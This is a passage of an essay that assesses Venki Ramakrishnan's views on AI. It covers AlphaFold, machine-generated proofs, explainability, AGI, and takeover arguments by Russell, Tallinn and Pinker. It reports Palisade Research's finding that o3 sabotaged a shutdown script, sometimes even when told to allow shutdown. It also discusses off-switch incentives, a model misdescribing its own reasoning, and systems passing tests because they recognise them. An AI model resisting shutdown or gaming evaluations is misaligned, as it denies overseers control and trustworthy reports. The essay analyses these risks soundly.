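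Ramakrishnan commented publicly in DeepMind's announcement on 30 November 2020, his last day as president of the Royal Society. He called the result "a stunning advance" that had come decades before many people in the field would have predicted, and looked forward to seeing how it would change biological research. He returned to the subject in October 2024, just after the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences had awarded half the Nobel Prize in Chemistry to Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of DeepMind for predicting protein structures and half to David Baker for designing new proteins (*The Nobel Prize in Chemistry 2024*, 2024). He told Levkanicova that AlphaFold was "a fantastic tool", but that the next challenge was to show how a protein interacts with its targets, and that most of that work was "still very much experimental". He added that the era of spending twenty years on one structure had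 gone, and advised young scientists to choose a biological question instead.

He expresses none of the essay's alarm in either comment, although AlphaFold is the kind of system the essay is about. Politeness may be the reason, but the 2017 talk contains a better explanation. He says there that nobody can understand a car without knowing how the engine connects to the wheels. On that view, explanation starts with a structure. Biologists who get a protein's structure from AlphaFold can then ask how the protein works, and the answer will be an ordinary explanation in terms of atoms and forces. Premise 4 therefore fails here, even though the first stage of the work depends on a black box.

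### AlphaFold's successors

Premise 3, about growing reliance, has held up much better. Google DeepMind and EMBL-EBI's *AlphaFold Protein Structure Database* offers more than 260 million predictions, which no number of experimenters could have produced. In May 2026 a rival system, ESMFold2, added another very large open collection (Callaway and Naddaf, 2026, *New protein-folding AI vastly expands on Alphafold's efforts*). By August DeepMind had broken up the AlphaFold team, whose task was largely done (Randolph, *Why Google DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team*).

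The newer systems focus on the interactions that Ramakrishnan had asked for. AlphaFold 3, from 2024, predicts how proteins fit together with other molecules, including DNA and possible drugs. Boltz-2, an open system from MIT, estimates how tightly a drug will bind. In February 2026 DeepMind's sister company Isomorphic Labs announced IsoDDE, which it says more than doubles AlphaFold 3's accuracy on a hard test of fitting drugs to proteins and finds binding sites from the protein's sequence alone. These tools do not simulate how a protein changes over time or how it behaves inside a cell, a limitation that Quanta Magazine's *How AI Revolutionized Protein Science, but Didn’t End It* (2024) pointed out when AlphaFold 3 was released.

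The company behind IsoDDE will not reveal how it works, which makes it opaque for a reason unrelated to neural networks. "We know nothing of the details," the computational biologist Mohammed AlQuraishi complained in Scientific American's *‘An AlphaFold 4’—scientists marvel at DeepMind drug spin-off’s exclusive new AI*. This secrecy looks like the more serious threat to the trust Ramakrishnan cares about. Heiner Linke, who chairs the Nobel Committee for Chemistry, told Mihai's laureates that AlphaFold deserved its prize partly because its makers had published it and trained it on public data, so that others could inspect and reproduce it. Competitors can't inspect or reproduce IsoDDE. It combines Ramakrishnan's two worries, because scientists' dependence on the company that owns the method keeps them from understanding it.

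### Theorems from machines

Ramakrishnan's boldest forecast is that a computer may one day produce a theorem "whose proof, or even whose statement, no human can understand". By late 2026, computers had produced many proofs that could be used to test this forecast.

On 6 October OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 mathematical problems. It withdrew three of them the next day because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...* (October 2026). The Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (November 2026) reports that about 45% of the manuscripts came with code in Lean, a programming language for proofs that a computer can check. A small, well-tested program checks each step and rejects the proof if any step does not follow from the earlier ones. If the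 proof passes and the theorem in the code is the one mathematicians had in mind, they can be about as sure of it as they are of anything.

Then, on 2 December, Anthropic posted a solution to the invariant subspace problem. *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (December 2026), on the site Matemáticas y sus fronteras, describes the solution. The problem is whether every operator of a certain kind, acting on an infinite-dimensional space, must map some smaller part of the space into itself. The answer is no, and the five-page proof gives a counterexample. Anthropic's researchers confirmed the argument, and a formal version passed the proof checkers.

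So far the forecast has not come true. Mathematicians stated the invariant subspace problem decades ago, and people can read the proof. They can also recognise new ideas in such proofs. Scott Aaronson reports in *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026) that the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz said OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture introduces a completely new construction. Moshkovitz had spent years on the conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to some problems. She could hardly have judged the construction to be new without following the proof's main idea.

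These proofs also differ from AlphaFold's predictions because a proof is a list of reasons. Anyone with the training can go through it without knowing anything about the neural network that found it, even though nobody knows quite how the network did so.

The number of proofs is more of a problem than their difficulty. If 45% of the manuscripts had checkable code, nearly 400 did not, and someone has to check those by hand. Even after a proof is checked, it may be a long time before anyone can explain why the theorem is true. Mathematicians care a great deal about this. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough for any map, using a computer to work through well over a thousand cases. Many of their colleagues were unhappy. William Thurston argued in *On proof and progress in mathematics* (1994) that this had little to do with doubts about the theorem, and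 that people wanted a proof they could understand. A version of Ramakrishnan's forecast could therefore still come true, with theorems that people could understand in principle but never get round to studying.

### Brains are black boxes too

Ramakrishnan himself raises the objection that people don't know how their brains reach conclusions either. He doesn't answer it, and says only that he finds the loss of understanding disturbing "nevertheless".

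But a scientist doesn't need to know how her brain had an idea, because she can give reasons for it that other people can check. The mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan filled notebooks with formulas, mostly without proofs, and said that a goddess had shown him some of them. Nobody could have explained what went on in his head, but other mathematicians accepted the formulas once they had proofs.

But this reply also defends some machines. A system that writes out a proof has given its reasons, while AlphaFold gives a structure and a confidence score, so people have to rely on tests, as they do with medicines. The biophysicist Michael Levitt makes this point in the People's Daily Online article: "biology is working with black boxes all the time", and drug regulators ask for evidence that a medicine is safe and effective, not for a full account of its mechanism. At Lindau, Jumper said that to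 test an AI system properly, scientists should know what was in the training data and what its makers held back, whether the test resembles real use, and how the system does on data from after its training.

One difference between brains and networks does support Ramakrishnan. Scientists make different mistakes because their brains differ, so a rival has a decent chance of catching an error. If a thousand laboratories use the same network, they will all repeat its mistakes. People may also not bother to check. The molecular biologist Walter Gilbert complains in Grove's *Could an AI ever win a Nobel prize?* (2026) that researchers treat the output of AI models as absolute truth when some of it is wrong or made up.

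Scientists have long made discoveries they could not explain. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that about 950 AI agents, searching a huge DNA database, had found an enzyme system resembling the gene-editing tool CRISPR. *Anthropic Says Its A.I. Discovered a New Enzyme System* (Bassi, 2026) reports that the company's experts do not know what the system does. But after human biologists first noticed CRISPR in 1987, they also took about twenty years to establish that bacteria use it against viruses.

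### Explaining the machine

Knowing how a machine found its answer matters most when nobody can easily check the answer. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs* (Zech and colleagues, 2018), for example, describes a network that often did worse on X-rays from hospitals outside its training data. The network could identify almost perfectly which hospital system an image came from. Because pneumonia was much more common at some hospitals than at others, this could help it predict pneumonia without detecting signs of disease in the lungs. Testing the network only at the original hospitals would not have revealed the problem.

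In November 2019, during Ramakrishnan's presidency, the Royal Society published a policy briefing called *Explainable AI: the basics*. It distinguishes systems simple enough for people to follow from those that need a second tool to explain them afterwards, for instance by highlighting the parts of an image that most affected the result. It argues that no single kind of explanation suits everyone, since an engineer looking for a fault and a patient facing a diagnosis want to know different things. It also warns that explanations have drawbacks and do not settle who is accountable for a decision. The briefing is more practical than the essay and says less about what scientists would lose.

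Researchers have since made progress on looking inside networks. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap* (2025), Schut and colleagues extracted chess ideas from AlphaZero, one of Ramakrishnan's own examples, and taught them to four leading grandmasters by showing them positions with the machine's preferred moves. All four then did better on new positions that used the same ideas. The sample is tiny, but the result suggests that people can sometimes gain the understanding that a machine has acquired without them.

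At the end of 2026 there was still no complete account of how any large language model reaches its answers. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues traced how one of Anthropic's models adds 36 and 59. One set of connections estimated the size of the answer while another worked out its last digit. When they asked the model how it had done the sum, its reply described carrying the one, the method taught in school. The answer was right, but the model hadn't used that method. The tracing gave the researchers satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

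Scientists can also ask AI for a model of a phenomenon instead of just a prediction. In Anthropic's *Teaching AI to build scientific models* (2026), Jakob Macke, Daniel Gedon and Stefan Wahl discuss how AI is starting to change how people build and interpret such models. If the result is a few equations whose terms mean something, scientists can analyze it like any other theory, and it hardly matters how the AI produced it.

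## Whether machines could match or rule humans

Ramakrishnan opens his essay with his former colleague Gérard Bricogne's joke that carbon-based intelligence existed only to help silicon-based intelligence evolve. He doesn't seem to take it very seriously. He argues that machines are unlikely to match human thought, and he makes another argument, about bacteria, to put the fear of computer overlords in proportion.

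### Whether AGI needs a theory of the brain

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a machine that can do the full range of intellectual work that humans do. Ramakrishnan describes it as a machine that will "think like a human and possibly develop consciousness". He is sceptical about AGI partly because people don't understand the brain in enough detail. Nobody knows what consciousness is, or even how a person remembers a phone number. To explain how we remember one, neuroscientists would have to work out how the brain recognises a number as a number, how it connects the number with a name and a face, and how cells store this information.

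Even if all of this is true, Ramakrishnan's conclusion that AGI is unlikely follows only if engineers have to understand how a brain does something before they can build a machine that does it. A mobile phone stores thousands of numbers and links them to names and photographs, and its designers didn't need any neuroscience. AlphaGo Zero is a better counterexample because it comes from his own essay. Nobody at DeepMind had a full theory of how strong Go players judge a position, but the program surpassed those players by playing against itself.

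Evolution is another counterexample. Ramakrishnan says that billions of years of evolution produced the human brain, and evolution works without understanding. Jaan Tallinn, in his essay for the same book, adds that evolution went from animal to human intelligence fairly quickly, despite obstacles such as the width of the birth canal. To repeat this by blind search, engineers might need far more computing power than they have. So ignorance about the brain is a good reason to be unsure when AGI will arrive, but a weak reason to expect that it won't.

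Ramakrishnan could reply that he meant a machine that thinks the way humans do. Brain science would then matter a great deal. But his argument would no longer apply to machines that do the same work in some other way, and he expects such machines to replace accountants and many doctors.

He also thinks that AI will need closer contact with neuroscience to become more humanlike, and names Demis Hassabis, Geoffrey Hinton and Zoubin Ghahramani as machine-learning researchers with a background in neuroscience. In January 2026, Hassabis put the chance of AI reaching human-level cognitive abilities by the end of the decade at 50%, according to Digital Watch's *The Day After AGI* (2026). At the same session, Dario Amodei of Anthropic expected systems that perform like Nobel laureates in several fields by 2026 or 2027. Both men run companies that benefit when people believe such forecasts, but they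 also see unreleased models that Ramakrishnan doesn't.

Consciousness is a harder subject, and nobody has a reliable test for it. Noema's *The Mythology Of Conscious AI* warns, much as Ramakrishnan does, that people who confuse themselves with their machines will overestimate the machines and underestimate themselves. It also points out that if people gave AI systems rights, they might be unable to turn them off, even when the systems acted against human interests. A mistaken belief that machines are conscious could therefore help them take over.

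### Kahneman and the one-layer perceptron

For the rest of his case, Ramakrishnan lists things that brains do and machines did not. The brain can throw a ball, ski a slalom, do mathematics and make music, and it can "invent games like chess and Go, not just play them".

Daniel Kahneman distrusted lists of this kind. In his note to the conference after the book, which Edge published, he recalled that someone asked his teacher Yehoshua Bar-Hillel in the 1950s whether computers would ever understand language. Bar-Hillel answered "Never", and immediately explained that he meant at least fifty years. On that definition he was probably right, since fluent language models came more than fifty years later.

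Kahneman also reminded debunkers that two brilliant people had brought on the "AI winter", a long slump in the field, by proving what a one-layer perceptron could not do. He meant Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert, whose book *Perceptrons* appeared in 1969. A perceptron is a simple neural network in which each unit multiplies every input by a weight, adds the results, and outputs 1 if the total exceeds a threshold t. Suppose a unit has two inputs, each 0 or 1, and should output 1 when exactly one of them is 1.

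- With neither input on, the total is 0 and the output should be 0, so t ≥ 0.
- With only one input on, the output should be 1, so w₁ > t and w₂ > t.
- Adding these gives w₁ + w₂ > 2t ≥ t, so the unit also outputs 1 when both inputs are on, which is wrong.

No choice of weights lets a single-layer network detect when exactly one of two inputs is on. With a second layer, one unit can detect whether at least one input is on, another can detect whether both are, and a final unit can subtract the second result from the first. The proof was correct about single-layer networks, but people took it to apply to neural networks in general. Ramakrishnan writes only that machines are "unlikely" to replace human thought, which is a more modest claim, but he has no proof even for one design.

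### The evidence by 2026

Ramakrishnan's best example comes from Eric Schmidt, the former chairman of Google's parent company, who said in an interview that it was a huge challenge even to design a robot that would clear the table, wash the dishes and put them away.

This held up for years. In *π0.5* (2025), the company Physical Intelligence described a robot that could tidy kitchens and bedrooms in homes it had never seen, though it often made mistakes. In October 2025 the robotics company 1X began taking orders for NEO, a $20,000 humanoid for the home. When Joanna Stern of the Wall Street Journal tried it, a person wearing a virtual-reality headset controlled it, and it took about five minutes to put three things in a dishwasher. Robots have probably improved since then, but machines had already solved many problems that people thought were harder than doing the dishes.

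The roboticist Hans Moravec gave a plausible reason for this in *Mind Children* (1988). Sight and movement evolved over hundreds of millions of years, and abstract reasoning over a far shorter time, so reasoning may well be easier to reproduce. If he was right, we can infer little about whether a machine can do mathematics from a robot's trouble with plates. By late 2026 AI had proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades.

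A computer had invented a game before Ramakrishnan wrote. In 2007 Cameron Browne's program Ludi combined rules from existing board games, played the results against itself and produced Yavalath, in which four in a row wins but three in a row loses. A publisher sold the game. Yavalath isn't as good as Go, but hardly any human designer has invented a game that is.

Ramakrishnan also doubts that machines will replace human "creativity and vision". The AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture is evidence against his doubt about creativity, since Dana Moshkovitz found a completely new construction in it. A mathematician who came up with that construction would certainly get credit for creativity.

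Vision is harder to judge. People had stated the conjecture, and finding a question worth years of work may take more vision than answering it.

Mathematics also has an advantage over most sciences because a computer can check a formal proof quickly, whereas a biologist may wait months for the result of an experiment. In January, Hassabis similarly said that the natural sciences were harder for AI than coding and mathematics. But Ramakrishnan's claim was about human thought in general, and a large part of it has already proved wrong. Most AI systems did one kind of task when he wrote, but by 2026 a single model could write software, prove theorems and help with research.

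### The argument from bacteria

Ramakrishnan's other argument starts from evolution. Like Daniel Dennett, he regards intelligence as one survival mechanism among many, comparable to the digestive or immune system. He thinks people fear AI because they believe intelligence makes them special. But humans are far from the most resilient species. If anything takes over from us, he expects it to be something like bacteria, which live in Antarctica, in strong acid, and around deep-sea vents hotter than boiling water. He is reasonably certain that computers "will never be the overlords of bacteria".

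Ramakrishnan's biology is slightly imprecise here, because the microbes that grow well above 100 °C are archaea, which look like bacteria but belong to a separate branch of life. Bacteria are still tough enough to support his point, as he has good reason to know. The ribosomes in his prize-winning structures came from *Thermus thermophilus*, a bacterium that lives in hot springs.

The argument does show that bacteria would survive almost anything that happened to humans, but surviving is different from ruling. Ruling another creature means making the decisions that determine what happens to it. Gorillas are much stronger than people, yet their survival depends mostly on what people decide. Stuart Russell uses gorillas in his essay to make nearly this point against critics who call "smarter than humans" a meaningless idea.

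Humans don't rule bacteria either. Antibiotics, several of which Ramakrishnan's group showed attached to the ribosome, can cure particular infections, but bacteria evolve resistance and remain plentiful. Humans still dominate gorillas, and computers could likewise rule us without ruling bacteria.

His explanation of the fear doesn't settle the matter either. Even if people worry about AI out of vanity, the danger may be real, just as someone who fears dogs because of a childhood accident may still be facing a dangerous dog. People could also worry because intelligence gave humans power over other large animals, which a better digestive system would not have done.

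Human fragility makes one version of the danger worse. Tallinn argues that advanced AI is an environmental risk. People die within minutes without oxygen-rich air at roughly room temperature and about 100 kilopascals of pressure. Machines don't need these conditions, and might prefer a colder planet because it would make computing more efficient. Many bacteria would survive such a change. Russell's essay also mentions an iron-eating bacterium that would be "thrilled" if a machine turned the planet into paper clips.

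Ramakrishnan leaves open whether AI will make humans subservient or obsolete. He then mentions bacteria one last time, but doesn't claim that they settle the question in his title.

### Russell on badly chosen objectives

Russell argues that takeover should be taken seriously because of how AI is usually built. Engineers give a machine an objective, and the machine looks for actions that achieve it. But people are bad at writing down everything they care about, and a machine may push whatever they left out to an extreme. This could happen even if the machine is not conscious and does not have a humanlike mind.

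One of his examples is a machine that has to make the oceans less acidic and uses up the oxygen in the atmosphere. Some invented numbers show how this could follow from the machine's instructions. Suppose there are 10 units of oxygen, and each unit the machine uses removes one unit of acid. If it uses d units, people might value the result at d × (10 − d), because they want both clean oceans and air to breathe. They would want it to stop at d = 5. But the engineers told it only to maximise d, so it continues to 10. This doesn't require any hostility towards people, and a more intelligent machine would only reach 10 sooner.

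Russell argues that a machine would have a reason to resist being switched off, because it can't achieve its objective once it is off. He takes this point from the AI researcher Steve Omohundro. Suppose success is worth V to the machine, and there is a probability p that someone will switch it off first. Its expected value is (1 − p)V if it leaves the switch alone and V if it disables the switch. Unless disabling the switch has serious drawbacks, almost any objective gives the machine a reason to do so, even if it has no fear of death.

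Palisade Research found something like this in *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models* (2025). It gave models simple maths problems and warned them that a script would shut the computer down partway through. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the script in 79 of 100 runs. When explicitly told to allow the shutdown, it still did so in 7. The setting was artificial and o3 is now an old model, so the results are weak evidence about current systems, but they show that a model can interfere with an off switch without anyone asking it to.

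Russell's remedy is to make machines uncertain about what people want. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Russell and a colleague worked out the mathematics in *The Off-Switch Game* (2017). Suppose an action has a 60% chance of being worth 10 to people and a 40% chance of being worth −10. If the machine goes ahead regardless, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. If it lets a person stop it whenever the action is bad, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 = 6, so the machine does better by leaving its off switch alone.

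This works only if the person can tell a good action from a bad one. Ramakrishnan's worry about losing understanding is relevant here, because people who can't follow a machine's reasons are poor judges of when to stop it. But he never discusses Russell's argument. His doubts about AGI concern consciousness and the complexity of the brain, and a machine could have a bad objective without a conscious or humanlike mind. He comes closest to Russell's concern when he imagines military systems that act on their own, faster than the enemy, and start catastrophic wars.

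In February 2026, Russell was still warning that AI systems might take control, with human civilization as "collateral damage", according to The Jakarta Post's *AI arms race risks human extinction warns top computing expert* (2026).

### Tallinn's runaway process

Tallinn goes further than Russell and thinks continued progress in AI could start a runaway process that "will likely kill everyone". He quotes the mathematician I. J. Good, who wrote in the 1960s that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. The idea is that such a machine could design a better one, which could then design an even better one.

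Whether this process grows without limit depends on how much each improvement helps with the next. Suppose each improvement is r times as large as the one before. If r is 0.5, the total gain is 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2, only twice the first improvement. If r is 1 or more, the total grows without limit. Nobody knows what r is, and it could change along the way. Digital Watch reports that Amodei's forecast relies on a loop of this kind, in which AI gets better at writing code and doing research. Such a loop could speed up AI research a good deal even if its total gains were limited.

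Tallinn is less careful with the opinions of experts. He cites a survey in which 40% of AI researchers called the risks from highly advanced AI an important problem, or one of the most important in the field. He then asks readers to imagine sitting on a plane when 40% of the experts believe there is a bomb on board. But researchers can call a problem important without believing that disaster is coming. In the survey, Grace and colleagues' *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the median researcher gave a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome such as human extinction. Most people would still get off a plane with a 5% chance of a bomb, so Tallinn could have made his point without exaggerating.

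### Pinker's reply

Steven Pinker comes closest in the book to defending Ramakrishnan's calm. Both men think people imagine AI too much in their own image. Pinker argues that intelligence is the ability to find ways to reach a goal, and that "being smart is not the same as wanting something". Humans want to dominate rivals because natural selection favoured ancestors who did, so a machine with no such history needn't want to.

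Pinker argues that goals come from outside the intelligence, so a clever machine needn't want power. This is a good answer to films about robots that hate people, but Russell agrees with most of it. He concludes from the same premise that a machine needn't want what people want. He can add that power is useful for almost any goal, so a machine might seek it without wanting it for its own sake.

Pinker also thinks that scenarios about machines with bad objectives are self-refuting, because they require people clever enough to build an all-powerful machine and stupid enough to put it in charge without testing it. They also require a machine that can rewire brains but can't work out what an instruction means, though he says that interpreting what people mean is part of intelligence.

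Language models have partly proved Pinker right, since they usually understand instructions much better than the literal-minded genies in these stories. But a machine can understand what people want and do something else, as o3 sometimes did when Palisade's researchers plainly told it to allow the shutdown. Testing also helps less than Pinker supposes if a system behaves well because it has recognised the test.

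His description of AI is out of date. He wrote that it worked only on problems that required no "stepwise, hierarchical, or abstract reasoning", but AI can now produce mathematical proofs, which require that kind of reasoning. He argues more persuasively that running a program faster doesn't produce understanding, because people have to test explanations against the world, which takes time. This is a reason to expect a fairly small r in some sciences. He also says that a superintelligent machine would be "an impotent brain in a vat" without human cooperation. Computers need electricity, factories and repairs, which people provide for now.

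Ramakrishnan can't use all of Pinker's argument, however, because Pinker is calm partly out of trust in institutions. Pinker notes that rates of death in industrial, domestic and transport accidents fell by more than 95% from their peaks, as governments and engineers learned from the statistics. Ramakrishnan thinks that most governments may already be powerless against a few large companies, and that nobody can resist the competitive advantages of AI. If so, companies might well hand control to machines before testing them properly, and people who already depend on computers would provide the cooperation that Pinker's brain in a vat needs.

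### What he has said since 2020

Ramakrishnan seems to have said little about machines taking over since he left the Royal Society. When he mentions AI in talks, he is usually discussing how the public understands science. Opening the Jaipur Literature Festival in January 2025, he called for more empathy and a bridge between the arts and the sciences. He said science had become "almost magical" to outsiders in an age dominated by technologies such as AI and gene editing (NewsDrum, *JLF begins*). That November, he stressed the need for sound scientific communication when AI and social media overload people with information (Sudarshan, 2025, *‘Scientific Information Must Be Verified Before Sharing'*).

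Ramakrishnan has long had this concern. Brockman's introduction to the essay in Epstein Exposed's manuscript quotes him complaining about the "huge amount of noise" on the web and about people who push their own ideas as if they were science. He doesn't seem to have proposed any rules for AI itself since then.

He has been more outspoken about technologists who want to live for ever. In *Why We Die* (2024), his book on the biology of ageing, he jokes that the tech billionaires wanted to be rich when they were young and, now that they are rich, want to be young. He thinks they are too ready to see ageing as an engineering problem they can hack.

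Ramakrishnan was still speaking on these themes in Mumbai on 5 December 2026, as Bhatt (2026) reports in *Will India Grow Old Before It Grows Rich?*. He described how experiments that joined the blood supplies of young and old rodents led companies to sell young people's plasma to wealthy customers. The entrepreneur Bryan Johnson took plasma from his teenage son but stopped because it was doing little for him. On 26 September, Ramakrishnan had also addressed a packed audience at a festival in Atherton, California, according to Pillai (2026) in *Nobel Laureate Venki Ramakrishnan On Living Longer, Techie Arrogance, & Frontiers in Biology*.

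Ramakrishnan is sceptical about both AGI and stopping ageing, and in both cases he thinks enthusiasts underestimate how complicated biology is. This argument is much stronger for ageing, because anyone who wants to stop a body from ageing has to deal with its cells, while an engineer who wants a machine to do mathematics can ignore the brain completely.

It is unclear whether Ramakrishnan has signed any of the public statements on AI risk. The best known is the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement from May 2023, which places the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton and Hassabis, whom he praises in the essay, signed it.
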